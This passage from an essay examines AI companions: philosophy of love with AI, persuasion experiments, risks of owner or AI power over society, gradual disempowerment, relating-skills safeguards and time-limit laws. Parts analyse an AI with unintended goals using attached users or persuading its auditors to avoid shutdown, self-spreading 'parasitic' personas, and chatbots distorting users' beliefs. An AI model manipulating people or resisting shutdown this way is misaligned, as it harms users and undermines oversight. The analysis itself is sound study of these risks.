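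Other philosophers are more cautious. Nyholm and Frank, in *From Sex Robots to Love Robots*, conclude that mutual love with a robot is possible in principle but hard to achieve. Valerie Tiberius, in an article featured by the University of Chicago's wisdom centre, argues that today's companion chatbots can't care about us and so can't be ideal friends. She adds that many human friendships aren't ideal either but are still useful or fun. She also says that some people learn from chatbots how to talk better with their human friends.

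Nyholm and colleagues suggest judging changes in love both by what people value about love now and by other values, such as autonomy and justice. An AI partner falls short of present ideas of love, because people want to be irreplaceable to each other. It might increase autonomy, because people could choose whom or what they love more freely, but many would find that abhorrent because love would no longer require vulnerability or compromise. Nyholm and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about love technologies in general. Their optimism is reasonable if AI partners become one option among several, but less reassuring if they replace all the others.

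### If companions have experiences of their own

Yudkowsky's essay is only about partners without minds. He set aside creating sentient partners, meaning ones that can have experiences, because it raises a different class of objections. If AI partners had experiences, romance with them would involve two minds, and Ana's partner might really love her. Men and women could still drift apart, but there would still be mutual love.

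One commenter, Kaj, thought this was the more likely future. He argued that most people would prefer a companion that has feelings, and that the easiest way to make one that convincingly seems to have them may be to make one that really does. Such companions would have lives of their own and join society alongside everyone else, so society wouldn't split in two. Current chatbots give some reason to doubt this. They can already sound as if they have feelings, though nobody knows whether they do, and Sahandi and Banks found that people can bond deeply with them without thinking they have any. Bostrom also suspects that people who got used to AI companions would eventually stop asking whether the companions have feelings.

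Sentient companions would also have interests of their own. A reader of the status-games essay asked whether creating a conscious being whose core motivation is to date you is a form of slavery, and thought it resembled grooming. A hedonist might not object if the companion enjoyed its life, and a desire theorist would have to admit that it was getting what it wanted. An objective-list theorist who values autonomy could object that it never had the chance to want anything else.

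If AI companions were sentient, the consequences could be far larger than the loss Yudkowsky feared. Imagine a billion people each had one. If developers had made the companions suffer whenever their users left, because this kept users talking, there would be a billion new victims. If the companions were happy instead, there might be twice as many happy beings as there would be without them. We can't rely on what companions say to learn whether they are happy or suffering, because developers can train them to say either.

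## Could companions give a company, a state or an AI power over society?

Some people now trust a chatbot more than they trust anyone they know. Whoever controls what it writes might be able to influence them on matters unrelated to the relationship, such as how to vote.

Companions' influence over their users could cause large-scale harm in three ways. A company or government that controls a companion could use it to steer votes and purchases. An AI system with goals of its own could use people's attachment to it to get their help. Or people could gradually lose influence over society, without anyone intending it, as AI takes over things they used to do for each other. This is called gradual disempowerment.

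### How persuasive are chatbots?

The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments on 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated how much they agreed with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

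| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had weeks to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The best individual persuader in the first two experiments moved people by only an estimated 9.9 points. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

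The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were hardly more likely to feel their partner had lied when more of the claims were false.

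A companion that behaves like a friend might therefore lose some of this advantage, since people telling it about their day wouldn't want a 300-word reply on housing policy. With short messages, it would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater, and it could talk to millions of people every evening, which no debater can do.

Chatbots can also change what people do. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that a conversation's effect on people's attitudes can be unrelated to its effect on their behaviour. For example, a chatbot might change a voter's view of immigration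 without changing how she votes.

Most of the effect also fades. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on new donations. An earlier paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

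But a companion could keep repeating its arguments. Suppose it talks about the same policy once a month, each conversation moves the user by 12.9 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. The shift after each conversation would level off at about 21.5 points (12.9 ÷ 0.6). This is probably too high, because it assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, and people get tired of hearing the same case. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test repeated conversations.

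### Does attachment add to persuasion?

All the persuaders in those experiments were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective, citing a study of friends who texted each other about voting. A companion might have some of that advantage.

Some indirect evidence suggests that companions could give whoever controls them power over society. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots increased users' reliance by 2.7 points on a 100-point scale that partly measured whether people acted on the chatbot's advice. The subject of the conversations mattered more. People who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot 8.6 points more than people who discussed politics, and the gap grew over the month. But people who rely on a chatbot for personal advice won't necessarily adopt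 its political views.

*I am here for you* (2025) had adolescents compare a chatbot that behaved like a friend with one that was open about being a machine. They felt much closer to the friendly one (3.62 against 2.83) but trusted it only a little more (3.95 against 3.64). *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites research that found warm and competent chatbots were better at persuading people to donate to charity, and that warmth nudged people to accept an AI's answers when they were unsure.

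None of these studies isolates the effect of an established bond on persuasion. To do that, researchers could randomly assign people to spend a month with a warm or a cold companion, then have each companion make the same case for a policy it had never mentioned. An unfamiliar chatbot could make the same case to some people in each group, to check whether a month of warmth had made them easier to persuade in general. Kirk worked on both the month-long trial and the persuasion experiments, so the expertise for such a study already exists.

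Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts, which could well disappoint anyone hoping to exploit attachment. But 14 minutes is too short to form much of a bond.

Attachment could matter even if it doesn't make any single conversation more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to get people outside a paid study to spend 14 minutes discussing a policy, and that political campaigns have always struggled to get people's attention. Companion users already choose to talk for that long, so an owner who wanted to influence their politics would already have their attention, which is the hardest thing to get.

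### A company or government that uses its users' trust

For an owner to turn private attachment into lasting power over a country, several things would have to happen:

1. Millions of people become attached to companions that one company controls.
2. The company, or a government that can give it orders, makes the companions favour a candidate or policy.
3. Enough users change their votes for this to affect the result.
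4. Nobody exposes or counteracts the campaign in time.
5. The winners make sure that nobody can remove them later (the weakest step).

Winning one election doesn't give a government control of the courts, the army or the next election. If voters can still remove it after four years, the country can recover, however badly it was governed. Companions might help a government that was already dismantling these checks, but companions alone wouldn't be enough.

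The third step depends heavily on how many people use the product. Suppose a country has 50 million voters and 4% of them use one company's chatbot for companionship, which is the share of American adults who use any chatbot that way. If the company persuades one in 50 of these users to switch from one main party to the other, the 40,000 switchers change the margin by 80,000 votes, or 0.16 percentage points, which would decide only a very close election. If it can persuade one in 50 of all the people who use its general assistant, and 44% of voters use it, as 44% of American adults use ChatGPT, the margin changes by about 1.8 points. The one in 50 is made up, but the comparison suggests that the number of users may matter more than how attached they are.

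Steering purchases would be easier to start, because it fits how companion apps already make money. A companion that recommended its owner's products could take a lot of money from lonely people. But to cause catastrophic harm, the owner would have to turn that money into political power, and would then face the same difficulties.

Competition among the many companies that make companions gives only limited protection against one owner controlling what everyone hears. If rival companies push in opposite directions, their effects on an election might cancel out, but each user may still hear only one side from a companion they trust. The market is also concentrated, with far more people using ChatGPT than any dedicated companion app. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if both sides of a dispute can use the best AI, the company that builds it can still choose which positions it will argue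 for.

Users could also quit if they discovered the manipulation, and a campaign run through their chats would leave evidence on millions of phones. *AI friends too cheap to meter* suggests letting people take their data and the chatbot's memories to another provider, which would make switching easier.

Warnings might also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) randomly assigned some people to read a warning before they talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their views, and found that the warning helped protect them. But those people had no reason to like the chatbot. Someone who has confided in the same companion for a year might think the warning doesn't apply to it.

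A government might get more power from listening to companions' users than from persuading them. Kirk and colleagues found that people were quite comfortable telling a chatbot personal things, with an average rating of about 68 out of 100 across all versions, even the cold ones. If the police could read those conversations, they could find out who disliked the government, who was planning to protest and who had a secret that would make them easy to blackmail, even if the companion never mentioned politics. This seems to me a more serious danger than steering votes, because a dictatorship already controls the courts and the army, and gaining that control is the hardest step for an elected government.

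### Users who fight to keep a model

The owner of an AI companion might not need to persuade users who already want the same thing it does. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users campaigned to get the old model back under the hashtag #bringback4o. *AI friends too cheap to meter* quotes a homeless user who wrote "I lost my only friend overnight", and another who credited two GPT-4o personas with keeping them alive. OpenAI restored the model within days.

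The campaign shows that users will defend a model in public and that a company may give in, but it is much weaker evidence of political power. We can't tell from the posts how many people took part, or how many were attached to GPT-4o and how many found it better for their work. Restoring an old product was also a fairly small concession for OpenAI, and the company still retired GPT-4o in 2026.

Similar campaigns could still make companions harder to regulate. Suppose a government plans to ban companions from pleading with users who want to leave. A company could tell all its users that politicians are about to change the personality of someone they love, and ask them to write to their representatives. Users have already objected to a milder measure. When Anthropic instructed Claude to tell very attached users that it couldn't be their main source of support, some complained that the company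 was mistreating the model, and others insisted on their right to date a chatbot.

This kind of power can block a law, but it doesn't give the company control of the government. It could still make every other harm from companions harder to correct, because the more people a companion makes dependent, the more voters will oppose doing anything about those harms.

### An AI with goals of its own

The model might also benefit from its users' loyalty. For this to lead to disaster, an AI would need a goal that its developers didn't intend, such as avoiding being shut down. It would have to recognise that attached users could help, and persuade them to campaign for it, give it money or let it use their accounts. Their help would have to give it so much power that nobody could correct it. This last step is the least plausible, because even thousands of devoted users wouldn't control a company's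 computers or a country's army.

GPT-4o's return doesn't show that the model had a goal of surviving. People also campaign to save television programmes, which have no goals. But if a company keeps the models that users would miss most, it will end up with models that people get attached to, even if none of them tries to survive.

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes something closer to an AI recruiting people. Lopez searched Reddit for users who believed they had "awakened" a conscious persona in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. Many of these users began posting manifestos written by the persona, campaigning for AI rights, and sharing prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. The personas shared many traits, including a quasi-religious interest in spirals. Some accounts eventually posted almost entirely AI-written text.

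Lopez calls a persona parasitic if it gets itself copied and also harms its user, and thinks most of the personas were parasitic. They harmed users mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, including users' inflated ideas of their own importance. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a surge that April and a decline in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

These observations come from one person and don't show how common the phenomenon is. Lopez had recorded 115 cases by hand and guessed that the true number was between about 2,000 and the tens of thousands. Even the highest guess is tiny compared with the number of people who use ChatGPT. The search could find only people who posted publicly, and few of them shared full conversations, so we often can't tell whether the chatbot or the user introduced an idea. One reader asked for data supporting the claim that most cases were parasitic.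 Another suggested that the users might be misguided altruists who thought they were helping conscious beings.

The personas could also have spread without wanting anything. A reader compared them to chain letters, which spread because they contain instructions to copy them. Lopez thought the harmful behaviour had most likely emerged without malice, but took seriously the possibility that it was deliberate. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, calls the discussion so far "fairly descriptive" and asks what the comparison with parasites would predict. Until someone makes and tests such predictions, the cases are better evidence that people will act on a chatbot's behalf than that the chatbot has a plan.

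The link to companionship is also less direct than it looks. Lopez was surprised that romantic or sexual role-play with AI didn't seem to make people more likely to be affected. Many of the relationships became romantic later, so attachment may have kept people involved rather than drawn them in.

### Would a hostile AI need companions?

A more basic objection is that an AI capable of taking over the world wouldn't need anyone to love it, because it could make money, break into computer systems or pay people to do what it wanted. A much weaker AI might benefit from people's affection, but probably couldn't carry out a plan that used it well.

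I think this is mostly right, but it leaves out a possible intermediate period when an AI is capable enough to plan but still depends on people who can turn it off. Public sympathy could then delay a shutdown by a few months, which might matter a great deal to the AI. Several things would have to go wrong at once for this to happen, so it is worth studying but not something to expect.

The AI might also need very few people. One attached engineer with access to the computers it runs on would be more useful to it than millions of attached teenagers. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. *AI friends too cheap to meter* quotes conversations in which LaMDA's replies described a deep fear of being turned off. Google kept control of the model, and nothing suggests that LaMDA was carrying out a plan. But Lemoine became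 convinced even though his job gave him more understanding of chatbots than most users have.

Hackenburg and colleagues raise the related worry that an AI with bad goals could use persuasion on the people who are supposed to check it. Someone who audits a model for months may talk to it more than most companion users talk to theirs, so the number of people who have companions is a poor measure of this danger.

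### Losing influence without anyone intending it

The risks described so far require someone, or something, to want power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without this. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people to function. A government that needs its citizens to work and pay taxes has to keep them reasonably healthy and cooperative. If AI does the work, the government has less reason to care what its citizens want.

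The same reasoning applies to culture, meaning the beliefs, stories and customs that people pass on. For most of history an idea could spread only if people repeated it, which somewhat limited how much it could harm them. An idea that killed everyone who believed it would soon have nobody left to repeat it. AI can now write stories, recommend them and discuss them with readers. It can also take people's place as friends and partners, which is why Kulveit and colleagues include AI companions in their discussion of culture.

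In a town where people bring food to a neighbour whose husband has died, children learn the custom by watching their parents. If everyone there gets most of their comfort from AI companions, fewer people visit and fewer children see the custom. It can fade without anyone abolishing it, and each person who stays at home may have a sensible reason. What the next generation learns about grief then depends more on what companies have trained companions to write.

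The steps from companionship to disempowerment would be roughly these:

1. People turn to companions for conversations they used to have with each other.
2. Companions become a major source of people's beliefs and values.
3. Training and competition shape those beliefs more than people's own experience does.
4. Companies and governments stop needing people's work or consent, so people lose the power to change course (the weakest step for companions).

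Companions could contribute to the first three steps, but the last depends on AI replacing human workers and officials, because people can still strike even if they hold odd beliefs and have artificial friends. Kulveit and colleagues argue that changes in the economy, politics and culture would reinforce each other, so companions might make people slower to notice or resist economic and political changes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they depend on AI advancing without interruption while people lose power. A long public backlash against AI would mean that condition was not met.

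Two researchers who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* later worked with researchers at Anthropic to look for early signs of disempowerment in individual conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call someone disempowered in a situation if the person has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. Since they couldn't see most users' values or what users did afterwards, they mainly measured whether a conversation could disempower the user.

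Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude risked seriously distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Excluding mild cases, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had some potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In some conversations, Claude told users that their partners were abusive and that they should leave them. In others, it wrote whole romantic exchanges for users and told them how many hours to wait before replying.

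Sometimes the researchers could see that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had done something they seemed to recognise as contrary to their values. Some had sent messages Claude wrote and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since people who regret a message may not come back to tell the chatbot.

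Among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, signs of actual harm were more common when the user was strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. Both were more strongly linked to harm than dependence or vulnerability. But a personal crisis could explain both the attachment and the harm.

The method has other weaknesses. Claude models classified the conversations, and more than 95% of their ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The rates are also per conversation rather than per person. Someone who has five conversations a day has about 1,800 a year, so they would experience severe distortion once or twice a year if it were spread evenly. More likely, most people never experience it and a few experience it repeatedly.

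The most worrying finding for developers is that users liked these conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. Such conversations had become more common in the rated data over the previous year, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had changed or different people had started leaving ratings.

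They suggest that this could spread from individuals to society through teams of people and AI. Suppose two speechwriters compete for work. One thinks through every argument herself, while the other accepts whatever a chatbot suggests and finishes five times as many speeches. If clients hire the faster writer, more political speeches will express values that nobody deliberately chose. The same could happen to advice between friends if people pass on what their companions tell them.

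Competition between companions protects people from an owner who wants power, but it may not stop companions from making decisions that users would be better off making themselves. Ten rival companies could each train their companions on user approval, and all ten companions might learn to do this. A user who switched between them would then get much the same advice from a different personality.

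## Would a companion that improves people's relating skills be safe?

One proposed safeguard is to judge a companion by its effect on users' relationships with other people instead of by how much users like it. A companion passes this test if people who have used it are better at human relationships, and have more or better ones, than if they had never used it.

Relating skills are the abilities that make human relationships work, such as listening, handling conflict and tolerating disagreement. Both the skills and the relationships matter, because a person can have one without the other. Someone with all of these skills could still spend every evening alone with an AI, while a man who has plenty of friends because a chatbot writes his messages might not know what to say when he meets them. The companion's effect also has to be judged against how people would have done without it, not how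 they were doing before, since many 19-year-olds would be better at friendship by 21 anyway.

The condition requires more than harmlessness. Knox and colleagues don't count failing to benefit someone as a harm, so a companion that comforts a housebound widow without changing her friendships could be harmless by their definition and still not meet the condition. That makes the condition too strict to justify banning products that don't meet it, but it could still be a good goal for designers.

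### Companions that encourage human romance

In an exchange with Raemon, who expected fewer people to look for human partners, Sotala imagined companions that by default encourage their users to pursue human romance as well, and help them succeed at it. He thought a combination of social norms and regulation might make such companions common.

Raemon doubted that companies would build such a companion, since Facebook doesn't suggest a break when it detects unhealthy use. Sotala replied that chatbots already help people do other things. Character.AI's front page offered bots for practising job interviews, and even Replika, which he thought more exploitative, sold a coaching mode. But unlike a job interview, a human girlfriend competes with the chatbot for the user's time.

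Encouraging people to socialise may also achieve little without practical help. In the month-long MIT and OpenAI trial, ChatGPT often reminded people of the value of human connection, but they still socialised slightly less by the end.

Sotala's essay gives two reasons why a companion might improve relationships even without coaching. First, people may imitate the way it treats them. Sotala quotes a man called Scott, who felt so supported by his AI companion, Sarina, that he wanted to treat his wife the same way. Scott believed Sarina had kept his family together, but Sotala doesn't quote his wife. Second, emotional needs may work like hunger. Just as someone who has eaten can wait for dinner, someone who already feels supported may be more patient with a tired husband or less afraid of being turned down for a date.

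One reader objected that a chatbot with no needs of its own could teach people that they don't have to work to understand other people's. Sotala answered that people are good at keeping different relationships separate, as they do with colleagues, children and dogs. This answer weakens his first reason, because if bad habits stay in the chat, good ones may too, and Scott's new kindness might not extend to his wife. The comparison with hunger still holds, because it doesn't depend on habits carrying over.

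In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people to chat with a companion or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Those with the companion reported a growing desire to connect with other people during the first two weeks. This counts against the fear that companions reduce people's desire for human company, though it also doesn't fit well with the idea that they satisfy a social need as a meal satisfies hunger. But the two groups didn't differ overall in loneliness, social health or their relationships with family and friends.

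### Can people learn relating skills from AI?

In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could teach people to comfort someone. They had 968 American adults each hold three four-minute text conversations with a chatbot playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or a parent. After each of the first two conversations, some participants received feedback from an AI coach, some watched short videos by a human expert, some got both, and the rest got neither.

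A language model then scored the conversations. It gave credit for asking the person to say more, acknowledging their feelings and showing understanding. It took points away for giving unrequested advice, dismissing feelings and turning the conversation to oneself.

| Help between conversations | Average gain (standard deviations) | Participants who reliably improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | (comparison group) | 2.9% |
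| Two videos, 92 seconds in total | 0.55 | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% |
| Videos and AI coach | 1.26 | 26.3% |

The coach's effect is large enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 84th. But people who had just as many conversations without help barely improved, so the improvement came from the feedback. An ordinary companion provides plenty of conversation but very little criticism. The videos also produced more than half of the coach's gain in a minute and a half, so people may not need a companion to learn these skills.

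The coach and the scoring model both ran on GPT-4o and used the same list of behaviours, so the coach taught people exactly what the scorer counted. To check the scores, the researchers asked 150 people to compare pairs of conversations, and the raters mostly preferred the higher-scoring ones. Kumar and colleagues estimate that an observer would prefer a typical coached response to an uncoached one about two-thirds of the time.

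The whole session lasted about 20 minutes, and an AI always played the person in trouble. The researchers say their results apply to strangers, acquaintances and colleagues. They say they didn't examine romantic partners, family or close friends, the relationships that matter most for births and for the survival of human love.

### Do the gains carry over to other people?

Researchers who work with autistic people have studied this problem for longer, because many autistic adolescents and adults have taken social skills training. *Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults* (2026) describes good evidence that such training improves social knowledge and engagement, but calls carrying those gains into everyday life a persistent challenge. It cites an analysis of 52 studies in which the realism of the training and the complexity of the skill were among the strongest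 predictors of whether gains carried over.

A trial of Noora, a chatbot from Stanford University, tested this directly. Noora makes a statement that someone might make in conversation, the user responds, and Noora comments on the response. Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* describes the randomised trial, which had 30 participants aged 11 to 35. Half practised with Noora ten times a day, five days a week, for four weeks, while the other half received no training.

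Lynn Koegel, who led the work, told Stanford HAI that much AI research shows autistic students improving within a program without showing that the improvement carries over to real life. So her team also recorded ordinary conversations before and after the four weeks. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, a review of randomised trials, reports that the training significantly improved participants' empathetic responses. PsyPost's *Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* reports that participants also improved in conversation with people.

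This is the most encouraging result for the condition, but only 15 people used Noora in that trial, and having better conversations is still several steps short of making a new friend. Stanford aims to enrol about 540 people in a larger trial, according to Find Trial's *Using AI to Improve Social Communication in Individuals with Autism*.

Robots have produced similar results with children. *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders* describes a trial in which 73 children received a behavioural therapy, the same therapy with a small humanoid robot called NAO, or standard care. Social communication improved most in the group with the robot. Because the robot was an addition to therapy, the trial is weak evidence about a machine that a child uses alone at home.

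Autism Answers Back's blog post *Noora* objects that the Noora trial assumes empathy consists of the signals non-autistic people use in conversation, and that it trains only the autistic side. An autistic woman might learn to say what her colleagues expect and find their company more tiring than before. Her skill score would rise while her relationships got worse, which is a good reason to keep both halves of the condition.

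### A coach and a companion do different jobs

None of this research shows that a companion people love would teach them to love each other. Koegel told PsyPost that her team didn't design Noora to replace a friend, and that it can't hold an open-ended conversation. In Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks*, she recommended having an expert in the room to make sure an AI is building communication skills.

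The human also has a different role. In Kumar's experiment, the human did the comforting, whereas most companions comfort the human. A user could therefore spend a year with an excellent listener without ever having to listen. Sotala hopes people will learn the skill by example, as children learn manners, but watching a skill isn't enough to master it without practice.

A companion could swap roles with the user by pretending to have had a bad day and then telling the user how well they responded. This conflicts with another safeguard. Knox and colleagues recommend that companions avoid expressing vulnerability, fear or suffering, because users may then feel they have to protect the companion. They allow an exception where the benefit depends on evoking such feelings and clearly outweighs the harm. The exception might cover role-play that the user asks for and that ends with the exercise,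 but it wouldn't cover a companion that is sad every evening at bedtime.

### What designers could change

Knox and colleagues recommend that companions complement human relationships rather than replace them, and much of their advice would help a companion meet the condition. It should be supportive when the user is busy, encourage time with friends and family, and react well when the user mentions them. It should disagree gently when it has reason to, because someone used to constant warmth may lose their tolerance for ordinary friction. It could also refuse to talk for a while after abuse, as a person might.

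They also want companions to support several people at once. In an app called Pengu, two people look after a virtual pet together, and a tabletop robot called ElliQ helps older people message and video-call relatives. These designs seem more promising than advice to go out more, because using the product already involves spending time with someone.

Besides the happy endings described earlier, Knox and colleagues recommend that companies track signs of harm, such as social withdrawal, alongside benefits, and publish evaluations even when the results are bad. They add that a company's legal form and the targets it sets for its staff could determine whether it builds a responsible companion. They call all these recommendations preliminary, and nobody has tested them together in one product.

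Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, in *The Code That Binds Us*, ask a broader question, namely what would make a relationship with an AI assistant appropriate. They mean this in a weak sense, as a minimum that no such relationship should violate. They take four values from human relationships:

- Benefit: the relationship's burdens shouldn't consistently outweigh what the user gains from it.
- Flourishing: it should leave users room to become the kind of people they want to be.
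- Autonomy: users should act on motives of their own, with enough information and without coercion.
- Care: the developer, who has more power than the user, should be committed to the user's needs.

Their main worry about flourishing is a relationship without friction. A companion that always agrees gives its user no reason to question their assumptions. Users may then expect the same ease from people, who have opinions and needs of their own. The relating-skills condition addresses this worry directly, but it covers only part of benefit and none of autonomy or care. For example, a companion could make someone a better wife while manipulating her into revealing private information.

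Manzini and colleagues also decline to say that every user should want an assistant to help them improve themselves. They think that demand would be hard to defend even between people. For example, people don't have to justify an old friendship by showing that it made them better at making friends.

### Measuring relating skills

A developer who trains a companion to meet the condition needs a score, and each obvious score has a cheap way to raise it.

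Asking users to rate their own skills is the easiest method and probably the worst. In Kumar's experiment, 87% of people said they had shown their partner understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the scoring model rated only 9% as having done so effectively. People's ratings of themselves were almost unrelated to their scores, so lowering everyone's rating by the same amount wouldn't fix the problem. A companion trained on self-reports could succeed by telling users they are sensitive, without improving their skills.

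Counting contacts can mislead, though it looks more objective. A companion could raise the count by prompting its user to send 20 acquaintances a birthday message, or by writing the messages itself, and friends don't benefit much from this. A user with two close friends would also score worse than one with 50 contacts who barely know him.

Ratings by friends are better because friends experience the behaviour that matters. Suppose Maya's five friends rate their friendship with her at 9, 8, 7, 4 and 2 out of 10, an average of 6. Her companion persuades her to drop the two who find her difficult, and the average rises to 8 although she hasn't learned anything. The developer could fix the list of friends at the start and count each lost friend as a zero, which would lower her average to 4.8. But that would give the companion a reason to keep her close to a friend who treats her badly. Friends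 might also give high ratings to someone who has stopped saying no to them.

A performance test avoids some of this by measuring what people do. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), a randomised study of more than 90 trainees, measured their behaviour separately from their confidence in their abilities. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) had 188 Americans aged 18 to 25 talk with AI. In some conversations, a language model steered the discussion to reveal how the person handled conflict. However, a companion could train its user for such a test, just as a school can teach to an exam.

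The most trustworthy approach would combine several measures that the developer doesn't use in training. Researchers could ask participants to name some friends, then randomly assign each participant to have the companion or not. A year later, they could ask those friends how things are going, without the friends knowing which group the participant was in. This would be slow and expensive, and much more useful for checking a finished product than for adjusting a chatbot every week.

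### A successful companion may lose its user

Suppose two apps each charge $10 a month. One helps its typical user find a partner, and the user cancels after six months, so the company earns $60. The other keeps its typical user for three years and earns $360. The first company needs six times as many new customers to earn the same amount.

The idea could still work. Driving schools make money even though their pupils leave, because they charge for lessons and get new pupils every year. A health service or an employer might pay for a companion that reliably made people less isolated, if someone could verify the results. Users may also stay. Sotala compares companions to pets and to the characters that novelists talk to in their heads, which people enjoy while also dating and marrying.

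The harder problem is that users may not want to be trained. Manzini and colleagues quote a woman who liked her Replika partner because "I don't have to deal with his family, kids, or his friends." The young adults in the interviews described earlier valued AI partners for similar reasons. After a bad day, many lonely people would choose a companion that never objects to being interrupted over one that points out when they interrupt.

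Their choice that evening may not match what they want on reflection. Manzini and colleagues distinguish the preferences people reveal by clicking from those they would have with good information and time to think. A company could ask new users whether they want a companion that challenges them, and then keep to that answer when the users are tired. But most participants in Kumar's experiment already believed they were good at comforting people, so those with the most to learn might see no reason to sign up.

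A regulator could require every companion to challenge its users somewhat, so that they couldn't switch to an easier one. But it would be much simpler to check that a companion encourages its users to see friends than to check that the users have become better friends to other people, and companies would probably do whatever the regulator checked.

### Which dangers would remain?

Companions would do most to protect human bonds if nearly everyone who used them got better at friendship and had more of it, because those people wouldn't be giving each other up. But an average improvement can hide people who end up worse off. If 90 users each gain one friend and ten users each lose five, users gain an average of 0.4 friends even though ten of them become isolated.

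Companions could even benefit each user while leaving everyone with fewer friends. Suppose people had four close friends each before companions existed. Once companions are common, people who have one have three close friends, and the few who don't have two, because others call less often. Each user then has one more friend than they would without a companion, but one fewer than before companions existed. Researchers could detect this only by comparing whole towns or schools, some with companions and some without.

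The effect on births is less certain. A woman with an AI husband and five close friends could meet the condition and still have no children. Sotala's version, in which companions help people find human partners, would do more to raise births. But births were falling before companions existed, so helping people form couples would remove only the part of the decline that companions cause.

Improving people's relating skills does least to limit the power of a companion's owner. An owner could have the companion coach users honestly in listening and handling conflict, and still use their trust to steer their votes or collect their secrets. Good coaching might make this easier, since people may trust a companion more if it helped them find a spouse. Knox and colleagues point out that people are affected by their friends' companions as well as their own, because influence spreads through social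 networks. If a user passes on a companion's opinion to one friend in ten, going from four friends to eight would double the average number of friends who hear it. But those friends could also argue with the user and notice when something is wrong, so it is hard to say whether the owner would gain or lose influence overall.

Coaching also gives the companion's owner influence over how people treat each other. Knox and colleagues worry that similar companions could make people more alike. Kumar's team looked for this but found little sign of it after one twenty-minute session. Participants copied one of the coach's suggested phrases in full in only 1.3% of later conversations, although about a quarter of conversations reused some three-word fragment such as "it sounds like". One short session can't show what would happen if a billion people spent many years learning from the same few companies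 how to apologise, flirt and end an argument.

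## Would limits on time or access make companions safe?

Any company can count the minutes its users spend with a companion, but a regulator would find it hard to check whether the companion has made someone a better friend. California, New York and China have all passed rules based on time. They have also banned some kinds of companionship for children, while for adults the rules mostly require reminders.

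| Law | Whom it covers | Main requirement | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Everyone | A notice that the user isn't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours | November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Known minors | A reminder to take a break, at least every three hours | 1 January 2026 |
| China's rules on humanlike AI | Everyone | A reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use | 15 July 2026 |
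| China's rules on humanlike AI | Minors | No virtual partners or relatives, and optional time limits | 15 July 2026 |
| New York, Article 48 | Minors | No simulated relationships or flattery, but no time limit | 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 1119 | Minors | Default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day | 1 July 2027 |

### What the laws say

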